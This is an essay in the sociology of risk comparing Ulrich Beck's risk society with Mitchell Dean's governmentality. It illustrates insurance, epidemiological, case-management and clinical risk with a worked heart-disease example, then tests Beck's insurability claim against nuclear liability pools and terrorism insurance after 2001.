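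Lait's (2010) review of the second edition of Mitchell Dean's *Governmentality* lists three models of government whose emergence Dean traces: dispositional, processual and reflexive. In the dispositional model, a ruler arranges people and things much as the head of a household would. The processual model takes shape when rulers come to believe that processes such as the economy or the health of a population have their own regularities, and that good government means working with them. In the reflexive model, which Dean dates from the 1970s, the object of government changes again. For example, a ministry practising processual government vaccinates children, while one practising reflexive government sets targets for the clinics that vaccinate them, publishes the clinics' results and moves money away from the worst performers. Chantraine and Cauchie find something similar in the work of Nikolas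 Rose, who described states that hand decisions and responsibility to agencies and confine themselves to evaluating the agencies' performance.

Both writers try to explain why people stopped taking expert institutions on trust. Beck said in 2006 that science, business and politics had gone "from trustee to suspect", because people now saw them as sources of risk as well as means of managing it. He attributes this change to hazards that these institutions produced and could not control, while Dean attributes it to a way of governing that treats every institution as something to reform and check, whether or not it has endangered anyone.

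If hazards cause the suspicion, as Beck argues, inspectors should be found mostly around reactors and chemical works. If it comes from a style of government, as Dean argues, they should be just as common in places without such hazards. England began publishing examination league tables for its schools in the early 1990s, for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Dean's account explains this much better than Beck's, but it has less to offer on why people protest against nuclear power stations and not schools.

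Dean also describes a historical period with a starting date, so the criticism of telling such stories applies to both writers. They differ because Beck's account includes a process that drives history forward. Modernisation produces side effects, and these carry society into its next stage more or less regardless of what anyone wants. Lait stresses that Dean rejects any scheme in which history has a destination. Dean made use of this in the second edition, which keeps every chapter of the first and adds a postscript on the financial crisis. During the crisis, political leaders looked for models in Roosevelt's New Deal and in Keynesian management of the economy, which neo-liberals had attacked as examples of too much government. A theorist who thought a process like Beck's drove history forward would have had to explain why it had reversed.

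According to Lait's review, Dean wants criticism to bring out "inconvenient facts", above all that programmes of government often fail to have the effects their designers intended. This bears on realism, because to say that a programme failed, a critic has to know what happened to the people it was for, and not only how the programme described them. If a safety agency records a falling risk while more workers die, the critic needs to know about the deaths. Dean's own kind of criticism therefore depends on something like Beck's hazards, whatever they are called.

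### Risk as the anticipation of catastrophe

Beck's replies to the charge of realism varied. In 2000 he claimed to be both a realist and a constructivist, and called the choice between the two "a rather pragmatic one". Aradau and van Munster find this somewhat puzzling, and object that it makes social construction an afterthought. That seems about right as a description of Beck, but it is less clear that it counts against him. He thought that Europeans worried more about climate change and Americans more about terrorism, and one can study that difference without doubting that the climate is changing or that terrorists kill people.

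Beck went much further in his 2006 lecture. "Risk means the anticipation of catastrophe," he said, and he borrowed from the sociologist Joost van Loon the idea that risks are never real but always "becoming real". Once an attack has happened, it is a catastrophe, and the risk has already moved to the next attack or to the loss of civil liberties. Beck added that without mass media, symbols and techniques for making dangers visible, "risks are nothing at all". He even called it irrelevant whether the world had become objectively safer, because people who expect destruction feel compelled to act anyway.

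Beck thereby concedes half of the first step in Dean's argument. Both men now hold that a risk exists in the way people approach the future, and both ask who decides how they approach it. Beck compared the power to define risks with Marx's relations of production, and said that those who hold this power can maximise the risks of others and minimise their own. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) he wrote of risk's "boundless thirst for reality", which is fairly close to Ewald's remark that anything can be a risk.

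Beck did not accept the other half of Dean's argument, that there are no incalculable risks. For Dean, treating something as a risk means putting it in calculable form, whereas for Beck it means expecting something, and people can expect what they cannot calculate. Beck said that where experience and science fail, people also draw on "imagination, suspicion, fiction, fear". His most striking example was the Iraq War. Governments went to war at least partly to keep chemical or nuclear weapons from terrorists, though they could not know whether terrorists would get them. Doing nothing would also have rested on ignorance, since the terrorists might really have acquired them. On Beck's definition, an incalculable risk is a catastrophe that people expect but to which nobody can attach a well-founded number, so the term is not contradictory. Beck could therefore accept that people construct risks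 and still reject Dean's conclusion, which is a better reply than the remark about being both a realist and a constructivist.

Beck did not keep to this definition, however. In the same lecture he said that "perceptions of global risk" have three features, one of which is incalculability, and explained that the consequences are "in principle incalculable". But these are consequences of a changed climate or an altered genome, not of perceiving anything. Twenty years after 1986, he was still switching between the response and the hazard. He also warned that a government which refuses to believe in climate change makes the catastrophe more likely, which makes sense only if the climate can change without anyone anticipating it. The new definition has the awkward result that, before 1974, CFCs were no more a risk in Beck's sense than in Dean's, because nobody had yet anticipated the damage.

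Beck gave some ground on incalculability, perhaps more than he noticed. He allowed that even global risks, taken individually, can be explained, anticipated and controlled through appropriate action. These efforts fail, he argued, because the risks accumulate and change as they cross borders, cultures and academic disciplines. This claim differs from the one he made in 1986 and is more plausible. An underwriter would recognise it as the problem of accumulating losses. But it seems to imply that people can handle the risks of a single reactor, which was long Beck's main example. He never dropped the old formula, though, and in *World at Risk*, an essay on the tasks of critical theory, he again lists incalculability among the characteristics of global risks.

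Beck credited Knight and Keynes with discovering that some futures cannot be calculated, and quoted a 1937 article in which Keynes said of the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." This supports the view that some events have no scientific basis for a probability, but it does not show that such events are distinctive of the late twentieth century. The price of copper is an ordinary business concern, and Keynes was writing before anyone had built a nuclear reactor. If businesses have always faced events to which they could not assign a probability, then only the size of the possible losses can set Beck's epoch apart.

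Rasborg (2012), in *World risk society or new rationalities of risk*, finds the same ambiguity between realism and constructivism throughout Beck's theory, including in what Beck says about knowledge and ignorance and about the mass media. He compares the theory with alternatives from Dean and the sociologists Jeffrey Alexander and Niklas Luhmann. He suggests that the world risk society may be a change in how late modern societies understand themselves, or a new form of governmentality in the welfare state, more than a new kind of social reality brought about mainly by technology. He wants sociologists to distinguish more specific "logics" or "rationalities" of risk.

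That is close to siding with Dean, and it seems like good advice for studying welfare offices or crime prevention. It creates a problem for studying catastrophes. A society's understanding of itself can change because its dangers have changed, because its newspapers have changed, or both. Someone who defines the risk society as a new self-understanding has no way to tell which of these caused the change.

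### The realist case against incalculability

In *Against Beck: In defence of risk analysis*, Campbell and Currie (2006) criticise Beck for not being enough of a realist, the opposite of Dean's objection. They call his criticisms of risk analysis groundless and reject his attempt to identify risk with the perception of risk. They argue that he misunderstands how risk analysts use probability and does not grasp some of the basics of insurance. They also defend the practice of allowing acceptable levels of exposure to toxic chemicals, which Beck had condemned.

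Critics have faulted Beck both for believing that risks are real and for confusing them with what people think about them. Both criticisms are fair, because he used the word "risk" in both senses. The two groups of critics have almost nothing else in common. Dean rejects incalculable risks because he sees risk as something people do by calculating, so there is no risk where nobody calculates. A realist can reject many of them because the chance of an accident doesn't depend on whether anyone has calculated it, and an engineer may be able to estimate that chance even if the accident has never happened.

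The usual way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented accident is to break it into parts that have happened before. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Nobody has seen all three fail together, but each figure comes from events common enough to count. This is a serious answer to the view that a disaster without precedent cannot be given a probability. Beck was inclined to that view, and he does not have much of a reply.

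Suppose that once in a thousand years a flood cuts the outside supply and drowns both generators. The yearly chance of losing all power becomes roughly 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the flood. An engineer can include the flood only after thinking of it, and one who hasn't will report 1 in 100,000 with every step of the arithmetic correct. For Dean both figures are risks, since both are calculable forms on which somebody can act, and a student of government could say a great deal about the offices that produced them. For the realist the figure of 1 in 100,000 is wrong. Beck's complaint about residual risk applies to the engineer who left out the flood, who cannot learn from the definition of risk or from the arithmetic how many other hazards are missing.

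## Dean's kinds of risk: insurance, epidemiological, case-management and clinical

Four kinds of risk are associated with Dean's work: insurance, epidemiological, case-management and clinical. Most people encounter them as an insurance premium, a public health campaign, a social worker's file or a blood test. Like an engineer's accident probability, each puts a danger into a form that people can act on. Dean described risk as a component of "diverse forms of calculative rationality" for governing individuals, groups and populations, so he needed to explain how these forms differ. Otherwise, the Foucauldian criticism that Beck treats all risks alike would apply to him too.

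Dean relies on Ewald for insurance, citing him twice on the chapter's first page. *Governmentality* also has a section on insurance in its chapter on risk. The French sociologist Robert Castel supplied much of the history behind the other kinds. His *From dangerousness to risk* (1991) traced how psychiatrists and social workers moved from judging individuals to making calculations about populations. Chantraine and Cauchie count Castel, Ewald and the sociologist Jacques Donzelot among the pioneers of this literature.

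Case-management and clinical risk are separated because they rely on different evidence, though one could treat them as a single kind because both concern one person. A case manager works from files, interviews and observation, and may never compare the person with anyone else. A clinician examines the person or orders a test, and usually needs population statistics to interpret the result.

| Kind | What people work out | Evidence | Who acts on it | What the person becomes |
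|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The price of a loss, spread over a pool | Claims and death records | Insurers and social insurance funds | A policyholder |
| Epidemiological | The rate of an illness, and the factors that go with a higher rate | Registers, surveys and long-term studies | Health ministries and public health agencies | A member of a population |
| Case-management | How worrying one person's situation is | Files, interviews and observation | Nurses, social workers and probation officers | A case |
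| Clinical | One person's chance of having or developing a condition | Examinations and tests | Doctors and midwives | A patient |

Heart disease can fall under all four kinds of risk. In an invented example that is not Dean's, a city has 500,000 adults, of whom 50,000 smoke and have high blood pressure. Each year, 12 in every 1,000 people in this group have a heart attack, compared with 3 in every 1,000 of the other 450,000 adults. A 52-year-old bus driver belongs to the higher-risk group.

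### The premium

An insurer offers a policy that pays 50,000 after a heart attack. If it prices the two groups separately, the driver's fair premium is 0.012 × 50,000 = 600 a year, and everyone outside the group pays 150. If it charges the whole city a single price, the fair premium is based on all 600 + 1,350 = 1,950 expected heart attacks and comes to 195 for everybody. The driver's heart is the same in both cases, so the difference of 405 comes from a decision about who should share losses with whom.

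A private insurer could not charge everyone 195 for long, because a competitor could offer the healthier customers 150. A single price therefore usually requires a law or a compulsory scheme, so the choice is political as well as actuarial. Following Ewald, Chantraine and Cauchie describe how social insurance in France's Third Republic put the idea of a social contract into practice. People's burdens and entitlements came to depend on rules they had agreed as a society rather than on a supposed natural order.

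The insurer asks the driver about smoking because smokers have more heart attacks. It doesn't need to know which customers will have one, or why, and it could use any other fact that sorted customers equally well. But a smoker may well take a premium of 600 as a reproach. In *The worry of uncertainty*, an interview in Politique Internationale, Ewald said that the concept of risk has always had a moral side, concerned with responsibility, as well as a technical one.

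### The rate

An insurer can accept a high rate of heart attacks as long as it is steady, but a public health official who starts from the same figures wants to reduce it. Of the 1,950 heart attacks, 1,350 happen outside the driver's high-risk group, because that group is small. If bakers put less salt in bread and everyone's rate fell by 10%, the city would have 195 fewer heart attacks a year. A programme that cut the rate in the high-risk group by 25% would prevent only 150. Nobody could say afterwards which people either measure had saved.

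In *Governing Noncommunicable Diseases Through Political Rationality and Technologies of Government* (2020), Yang, Mamudu and Mackey studied 49 international policy documents, most of them from the World Health Organization and the United Nations. The documents mostly presented heart disease, cancer, diabetes and similar illnesses as risks to populations. Governments had agreed, for example, to cut average salt intake by 30% and the risk of premature death from these diseases by 25%, which are targets for whole countries rather than individuals.

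However, the measures in the documents treated people quite differently. Proposals on tobacco relied on taxes and regulation, which work whether or not the smoker agrees, while proposals on exercise relied heavily on training people in better habits. This supports Dean's point that the significance of a risk depends on what people attach it to. An official could cite the same heart attack rate to justify charging the driver more for cigarettes or sending the driver a leaflet about walking.

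Population figures are also used to advise individuals. Glasgow (2005), in *The Private Life of Public Health*, examined policy on chronic disease in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and found that all three increasingly treated health as something individuals should manage and invest in. Carvalho, writing on risk in public health, thinks that such methods encourage people to monitor themselves, although some resist. Zinn (2004), in *Literature Review*, a survey of the sociology of risk, reports the criticism that governmentality studies focus much more on what institutions try to make of people than on how individuals respond. The last column of the table has the same weakness, since it lists the roles that institutions offer but not how the bus driver responds to them.

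### The file

A nurse at the driver's health centre looks after people with high blood pressure. The driver's file records two missed appointments, night shifts and a habit of stopping the tablets whenever things seem fine. On the telephone, the driver mentions a brother who died of a heart attack at 50 and says there is no point in worrying. The nurse writes "high risk" in the file and arranges a weekly visit. The nurse has not looked up a rate at any point, and a colleague with the same file might have written "medium".

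Castel described an older and harsher version of this judgement. When nineteenth-century psychiatrists called a patient dangerous, they were guessing at what the patient might do, although they seemed to be reporting a quality of the patient. Only an attack could prove them right. Castel therefore held that there can only be "imputations of dangerousness". He also explained that psychiatrists tended to lock patients up when in doubt because they would be blamed if a patient at liberty killed somebody, whereas nobody would find out if they had confined a harmless person.

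Weekly visits are much kinder than an asylum, but it is just as hard to tell whether they were needed. If the driver stays well, the visits may have worked or the driver may never have been in much danger. *The Inductive Prevention Paradox* examines this problem through interviews and observations in two British secure units, one for mental health patients and one for people with learning disabilities. Staff there have to judge what a patient would do with fewer restrictions, but the restrictions remove most of the evidence.

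Confinement was also limited in practice because psychiatrists had to diagnose people one at a time and asylums were expensive. The number of inmates in France levelled off at around 100,000. In the mid-nineteenth century, the psychiatrist Bénédict Morel had already proposed something closer to epidemiology. He linked the frequency of mental illness among the poorest people to bad food, alcohol and poor housing, and wanted the authorities to keep special watch over these groups. But he had no technique for acting on a whole population, so his preventive work reached only people who were already confined.

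Castel thought that administrators had since found the technique. In 1976 France began to install GAMIN, a system for examining every infant at a few days, a few months and two years of age. The records combined medical facts with social ones, such as whether the mother was unmarried, under age or foreign. Certain combinations set off an automatic alert, and a social worker or other specialist then visited the family to see whether there was any real danger.

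GAMIN combined two of Dean's kinds of risk. The alert was epidemiological, because it depended on factors and not on anything a particular mother had done, but the visit that followed was case management. Castel worried that specialists in such systems would end up carrying out decisions that administrators had made from the data. This could easily happen to the bus driver's nurse if the health centre bought software to select patients for visits. The nurse would still go to the driver's home but would no longer decide who needed a visit.

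### The test result

Later the driver has chest pain, and a doctor orders a test for narrowed arteries. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients with this age, history and kind of pain have a serious narrowing. The test detects 90% of these narrowings and gives a false alarm in 20% of people without one. Among the 1,000, it will produce 180 correct alarms and 160 false ones. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 180 in 340 chance of a serious narrowing, or about 53%. A negative result reduces the chance to 20 in 660, or about 3%.

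If doctors gave the same test to 1,000 younger people without pain, of whom only 20 had a narrowing, they would get 18 correct positive results and 196 false ones. Someone who tested positive would then have about an 8% chance of having a narrowing. The doctor has to place the driver in some population to interpret the result, so clinical risk usually relies on epidemiology. But clinical risk attaches the figure to one body and leads to its treatment, whereas the official responsible for the salt policy never has to meet the driver.

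The driver is now a patient and may have to take tablets for life, even if the pain never returns. The doctor also has to choose which mistake to worry about more, because a doctor who sets a low threshold for further treatment will send more healthy people for invasive procedures, while one who sets a high threshold will miss more narrowed arteries. *Fear, Risk, and the Responsible Choice*, a paper on efforts to reduce caesarean sections in rich countries, argues more generally that identifying a risk always means putting some harms ahead of others.

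### Risk without a probability

The nurse's judgement fits badly with Dean's definition, because Dean holds that risk puts reality into "a calculable form" and the nurse calculated nothing. On the ordinary contrast between risk and uncertainty, "high risk" in the driver's file describes an uncertainty.

One can defend Dean here. The nurse has perhaps 60 patients and time for 20 visits a week, so has to rank them, and ranking is a modest kind of calculation. Dean's wording allows for this, since he calls risk a component of calculative rationality and doesn't say that every risk is a number. Zinn quotes O'Malley distinguishing everyday prudence from "both statistical and expert-based calculation", which implies that experts can calculate without statistics. By that distinction, the nurse would be calculating, while the driver who gave up smoking after a brother's death would just be prudent.

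This seems a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes Dean's low standard for "a calculable form" even lower, which weakens his case against Beck. By this standard, a minister's adviser who has never seen any accident statistics could produce a risk just by ranking "reactor accident" above "flood". If Dean requires a probability instead, he can no longer count case management as a kind of risk.

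It is probably better to keep case management as a kind of risk and loosen the definition, because nurses, probation officers and social workers do govern people by calling them high-risk. But an insurer cannot calculate a premium from the ranking "high", and an official cannot work out a city's rate of heart attacks by adding up nurses' files. Showing that a hazard can be put into one of these forms therefore does not show that it can be put into the others.

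### No single threshold

The driver can be a policyholder, a member of a population, a case and a patient in the same week. This is a problem for Beck's argument, because he treated insurers' refusal of cover as the sign that a society had left the age of calculable risk. Suppose the insurer declines to renew the driver's policy after the positive test. It may have refused because the doctor's figure was so informative. The refusal shows only what one private business will not cover. The other three ways of governing the disease continue, as the official still counts heart attacks, the nurse still visits and the doctor starts treatment.

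Older methods also survive alongside newer ones. In *Government and Control*, Rose observed that demands for the preventive detention of dangerous individuals coexisted with routine, largely invisible work to assess and manage risk. Castel's dangerous patient had not disappeared when the statistical systems arrived. If methods overlap like this, it is hard to date a society's passage from one age of risk to the next. Aradau and van Munster found the same difficulty when they looked for Beck's threshold between early and later modernity.

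But Dean's allies also describe thresholds. Castel wrote that practices in medicine and social work had evolved slowly until they passed a threshold and became something new. Chantraine and Cauchie discuss a similar claim about prisons, made by the American scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon in 1992. Feeley and Simon argued that prison authorities, who had once tried to understand and reform each offender, were turning to statistics to sort offenders into groups and limit the harm those groups could do. These claims concern particular institutions, so a researcher can check them against prison or hospital records. Such turning points can occur even if there are several kinds of risk, but that variety makes it unlikely that insurance, medicine, prisons and nuclear power all passed one at the same time.

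Beck has a partial answer, because he later classified threats too. *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* separates threats that people attribute to God or nature, risks that actuaries can calculate and insurers can compensate, and "manufactured uncertainties", which depend on human decisions. Beck argued that public conflict now typically arises over these uncertainties rather than over calculable risks. His claim is now about what people fight over, so it allows for calculable risks, and the bus driver's four kinds of risk are no objection to it.

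That version avoids the problem of a single threshold, but it is doubtful as a description of politics. Americans fought for years over whether insurers could turn away people with diabetes, whose risk can be calculated. People also argue about screening, vaccination and cigarette taxes. Beck's view survives only as the narrower claim that there are some hazards none of the ordinary methods can handle.

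### A loss that takes the pool with it

Dean's four kinds of risk do little to answer that narrower claim. Their methods all depend on hazards that, like heart attacks, happen often and to one person at a time, and leave the insurer, the statistician, the nurse and the doctor in place to deal with the next one.

In the example, the insurer that covers the whole city expects to pay out 97.5 million a year, with a standard deviation of only about 2.2 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills everyone in the city, including the insurer's staff and the policyholders' families. The fair premium for 50,000 of cover against it is easy to calculate, at 0.50 a year, but there would be no reason to buy the policy, because no one in the city would be left to pay or receive the claim. An insurer in another city could pay distant relatives if it could find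 25 billion, but not if the accident destroyed the other cities as well.

Dean wrote that risk represents events "so they might be made governable". In this case somebody has made the event calculable, but insurance still cannot govern it. No institution exists that could bear the loss, and a better estimate would not create one.

The official could treat the accident as a rate, in which case a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of losing 500,000 people averages five deaths a year. Heart attacks kill far more, so the official might reasonably spend the money on salt. But the average leaves out the timing of the deaths. There would be none, year after year, until one accident killed all 500,000 people and destroyed the city's schools, firms and government.

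Clinical risk assessment doesn't work for the destruction of a city, because too few cities have been destroyed to show which warning signs come first and how often they are false alarms. A doctor can interpret the driver's test because researchers have compared earlier results with what they later found in patients' arteries. An engineer can test a valve in the same way, since valves fail often enough to provide cases for comparison.

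Of Dean's four kinds of risk, case management applies best to incalculable hazards because it doesn't require frequencies, which is also why it fits his definition of risk worst. An inspector can keep a file on a reactor, note late repairs and tired staff, and judge it "high risk" without knowing how often such reactors fail. But a nurse has known other patients who had heart attacks, and colleagues will review the file if this patient has one. The inspector may never have seen a serious accident. The incentive that Castel described could also reverse. Psychiatrists erred towards locking people up because they were certain to be blamed if a patient killed someone. An inspector who closes a safe reactor will face immediate complaints from its owners, but one who leaves a dangerous reactor running will face no inquiry if the accident kills everyone who could hold one.

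Pandemics fall between heart disease and the destroyed city. During a pandemic, epidemiologists can count the sick and estimate rates, and doctors can test and treat individual patients. Yet *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* finds that private insurance could play only a limited role in covering the losses from COVID-19, because a pandemic strains the usual conditions of insurability. The paper adds that a suitable legal framework might allow insurers to do more. This is good evidence for Dean's view that risk takes several forms, since some of them worked while another mostly did not. But the forms that worked needed hospitals, laboratories and a population of survivors, so they might fail in a larger catastrophe.

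Dean's defenders can reply that nobody claimed the list was complete. Aradau and van Munster add "precautionary risk" for catastrophes that governments want to avoid by any means, and other writers have added methods that use simulation instead of past cases. A longer list answers the complaint about omission, but precaution means acting before anyone has established a probability. Dean could accept it as a fifth way of governing, though he could hardly call it a risk without giving up the definition that ruled out incalculable risks.

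## 2001 to 2009: terrorism insurance and catastrophe bonds as a test of Beck's claim

Beck argued that a society passes beyond calculable risk where private insurers refuse cover. This is the easiest part of his theory to check, because insurers write sums, prices and dates into their contracts. His usual example was the nuclear reactor, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he and his critics also argued about terrorism. In both cases private companies sold some cover but declined to sell more, so testing his claim means examining how much they sold, how they set the price and who promised to pay for the remaining losses.

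### The insurance of nuclear reactors

When Beck wrote in 1986 that atomic plants were neither privately insured nor insurable, American insurers had been covering them for almost thirty years. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power and ensure some compensation for accident victims. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of each American reactor site now buy $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is a pool of insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers). A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this cover in 2025.

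The pools paid claims after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. Some families returned money, several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also reimbursed the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. The accident cost them about $71 million, out of $140 million of cover available at the time.

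A second layer of money comes from the nuclear industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that if the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country have to contribute, whichever plant had the accident. They owe at most about $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to about $15.8 billion, and the private insurance brings the total to $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would decide whether to pay victims anything more, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from. Owners can also limit their contributions to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount.

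The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. If three reactors failed at one American site, the limit would be $47.8 billion, and the private insurers' $500 million would cover about 0.6% of a loss on Fukushima's scale. A family living nearby could not buy its own policy to cover the difference, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

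Beck was therefore wrong to say that private insurers would not cover a reactor, but right that they would not cover most of what a severe accident could cost. Congress set the Act's limit on liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, without first establishing how much damage a reactor could do. Critics call this a subsidy, while supporters argue that victims get paid sooner and more reliably than they would by suing. The $16.3 billion figure would be larger if Congress required larger contributions, and it does not measure how bad an accident can be.

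The industry's layer poses another problem for Beck. It exists because a law obliges reactor owners to insure one another, and no commercial insurer offers it. At least part of the unwillingness to bear nuclear losses therefore disappeared when Congress changed the rules.

### What insurers paid for in 2001

Insurers covered terrorism before they considered what to charge for it. In *Terrorism Insurance 2005*, an article for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan found that before September 2001 standard American commercial policies covered terrorist damage without naming it or charging for it. Insurers did not change this even after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Losses from terrorism had been small, and attacks had been largely unrelated to one another.

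One estimate put the insured losses from September 11 at $32.5 billion, nearly twice those from Hurricane Andrew, the previous record. Others put the figure at around $40 billion. About a third of the lower figure went to businesses that could not operate, and the rest mostly to property owners, injured workers and the families of the dead. Nearly 150 insurers and reinsurers shared the bill, and European reinsurers paid the largest part. Fifteen days after the attacks, an industry representative told Congress that the losses would be paid, although insurers might have tried to refuse because policies routinely exclude acts of war and President Bush had called the attacks a new kind of war.

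Insurers bore one of the largest losses in their history without having calculated it. They could pay because they had capital and the premiums from their other business. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insurance is possible only where risks can be calculated. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied how American insurers and the government dealt with the attacks. They found that the system compensated the losses reasonably well, though with "various tribulations", and concluded that the evidence challenged many of Beck's contentions about catastrophes and insurability.

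One dispute shows how insurers limited their payouts. After the attacks, the aviation authorities grounded civilian aircraft across the country, and the city of Chicago claimed for lost business. Its insurers refused, and the city lost the dispute in March 2004 because its policy covered only interruptions that resulted directly from an insured peril. Beck had said that modern catastrophes have no boundary in space, and the economic effects of September 11 did spread far beyond New York. But the insurers had written a boundary into the contract, and everyone outside it, including Chicago, bore their own losses.

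### Withdrawal, and new prices

Many reinsurers then cut back their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Ordinary insurers still had their old policies but could no longer pass on much of the risk. They warned that another attack of similar size could damage the industry beyond repair, and asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. By early 2002, 45 states had agreed. The main exception was workers' compensation, which by law must cover injuries at work whatever the cause.

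At this point Beck's criterion seemed to be satisfied. But the refusal did not last long everywhere, as Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, found by following the congressional debates on terrorism insurance from 2001 to 2007. His best evidence is the testimony of the director of aviation at New Orleans airport. Before the attacks, the airport had $300 million of cover against essentially all risks, including terrorism, for $321,000 a year. After 20 September 2001 it could get only a policy that excluded terrorism. Then an insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and another offered the same amount for just over $300,000. By the fourth week of October the airport had an offer of a further $100 million for $573,000. The price had gone from $9,000 per million of cover to about $6,000 and then $5,730, without any help from the government.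 (The last offer may have been cheaper partly because the extra cover would pay only after the first $50 million had run out.)

Other buyers did much worse. Before the September 11 attacks, O'Hare airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism insurance. Afterwards it could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The price per million dollars of cover rose from $167 to $46,000. The new premium would equal the expected loss if terrorists caused $150 million of insured damage about once every 22 years. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan mention firms that paid even higher rates, such as $900,000 for $9 million of cover, and say the likelihoods these prices implied looked unrealistic.

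The premiums were high because insurers were charging extra for what they did not know about the risk. Studies from before 2001 had found that actuaries and underwriters recommend considerably higher premiums when the probability or size of a loss is ambiguous. After the attacks, many insurers worked out how much they could lose in one place and limited that amount, without trying to estimate the probability of an attack. An underwriter can do this without data on how often attacks occur, provided someone will pay the premium.

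Within a few years the industry had a tariff. The Insurance Services Office, an advisory body whose figures many insurers use, sorted American cities by their danger of attack. For a $10 million building with $5 million of contents, it gave the following prices for terrorism cover in 2005:

| Place | Yearly price | Years of premiums needed to pay for one total loss |
|---|---|---|
| New York, San Francisco, Washington, Chicago | $50,000 | 300 |
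| Boston, Seattle, Los Angeles, Houston, Philadelphia | $6,200 | About 2,400 |
| Rest of the country | $300 | 50,000 |

An actuary from the Consumer Federation of America presented these figures to the Senate in 2004 as proof that insurers could predict terrorism, though not precisely: "it is doable and it is being done". Bougen treats the figures as evidence that insurers had established local, calculable compensation, contrary to what one would expect from Beck's theory.

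The tariff shows that insurers had set prices for terrorism cover, but it is less clear that they had learned anything about the frequency of attacks. Nobody had a long enough record of terrorism in Ohio or New York to work that out from experience. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan explain that the new terrorism models were designed mainly to estimate an insurer's losses under many scenarios, and were poorly suited to estimating how likely any of them was. Government agencies kept much of the relevant information secret, and terrorists could switch to another target if one became too well protected. An industry representative told Congress in 2005 that "a lot of what we are doing here on terrorism really is guesswork". The tariff fits both Dean's account of risk, since people could calculate with it and act on it, and the objection Beck would make, that the insurers were presenting their ignorance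 as numbers.

O'Malley answers that much insurance has always been like this. In a later essay he complains that Beck, "like most social scientists unfamiliar with the actual workings of insurance", assumes that insurance relies entirely on actuarial method. His main counter-example is the fire insurers who did without actuarial tables well into the twentieth century. He adds that even insurers who have tables often use them only as a guide to a business decision, and that small life insurance markets can be very profitable without the volumes of data the theory requires.

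If insurers managed for so long without good statistics, then a lack of statistics cannot by itself explain why they refuse to cover something. This is a serious problem for Beck, who treated the two as equivalent. But an insurer who misjudges the risk of fire can learn of the mistake from the next year's claims, whereas one who misjudges the risk of terrorism in Manhattan may see no claims for decades and then lose everything in a single attack. O'Malley's example therefore refutes the argument from missing probabilities but does not answer the argument from the size of the loss.

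### The federal backstop

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial clients, who could decline it, and let the market set the price. In return, the government promised to pay most of the losses from a large attack. The first version covered only attacks on behalf of foreign persons or interests, so it would not have applied to the Oklahoma City bombing.

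Under the rules for 2005, an insurer would first pay losses equal to 15% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. Above that, the government would pay 90% and the insurer 10%. An insurer with a deductible of $1 billion and claims of $5 billion would pay the first billion and a tenth of the other four, or $1.4 billion in all, and the government would pay $3.6 billion. The Treasury could later recover part of its money through a surcharge on property and casualty policies, including those of people who had never bought terrorism cover. The arrangement applied to total losses of up to $100 billion a year, beyond which the Treasury would have to decide who paid what.

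The government charged insurers nothing for this promise. Prices fell by half between early 2003 and 2004, and the share of businesses buying terrorism cover rose from 20–30% to around half.

Congress passed the law as a temporary measure, to give private insurers three years to build a market of their own. It then renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019 (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). The current version expires on 31 December 2027. The House of Representatives voted on 29 June 2026 to extend the programme through 2034 (Office of Congressman Mike Flood 2026, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*). The Senate passed its own bill, also running until 2034, by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism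 Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differed, so the chambers still had to agree on a single text. No attack has yet triggered a federal payment under the programme.

The Act was meant to be temporary but has lasted 24 years, and private insurers have still not taken the risk back, which looks like good evidence for Beck. Bougen thinks that lobbying, more than any real inability to insure, got the Act passed and kept it alive. Insurers stood to gain free reinsurance, and their customers stood to gain cheap cover. In 2002, senators cited the difficulties of the owners of Disney World, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Seattle Mariners' stadium, among others. When the Act first came up for renewal in 2005, an association of insurance agents reported that its members had contacted Congress 1,500 times in 24 hours.

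Bougen found that an insurance representative changed a claim like Beck's during a single hearing in October 2001. In written testimony, the witness called terrorism "not quantifiable and therefore not insurable within the finite resources of the insurance industry". Speaking to the committee, whose members kept insisting that any help must be temporary, the same witness said that it was not quantifiable "at this stage". This changed the claim from one about a limit in the hazard to one about a gap in the industry's knowledge. Bougen doesn't claim to know whether the witness was yielding to pressure or was unsure. Some legislators suspected that the industry was taking advantage of them.

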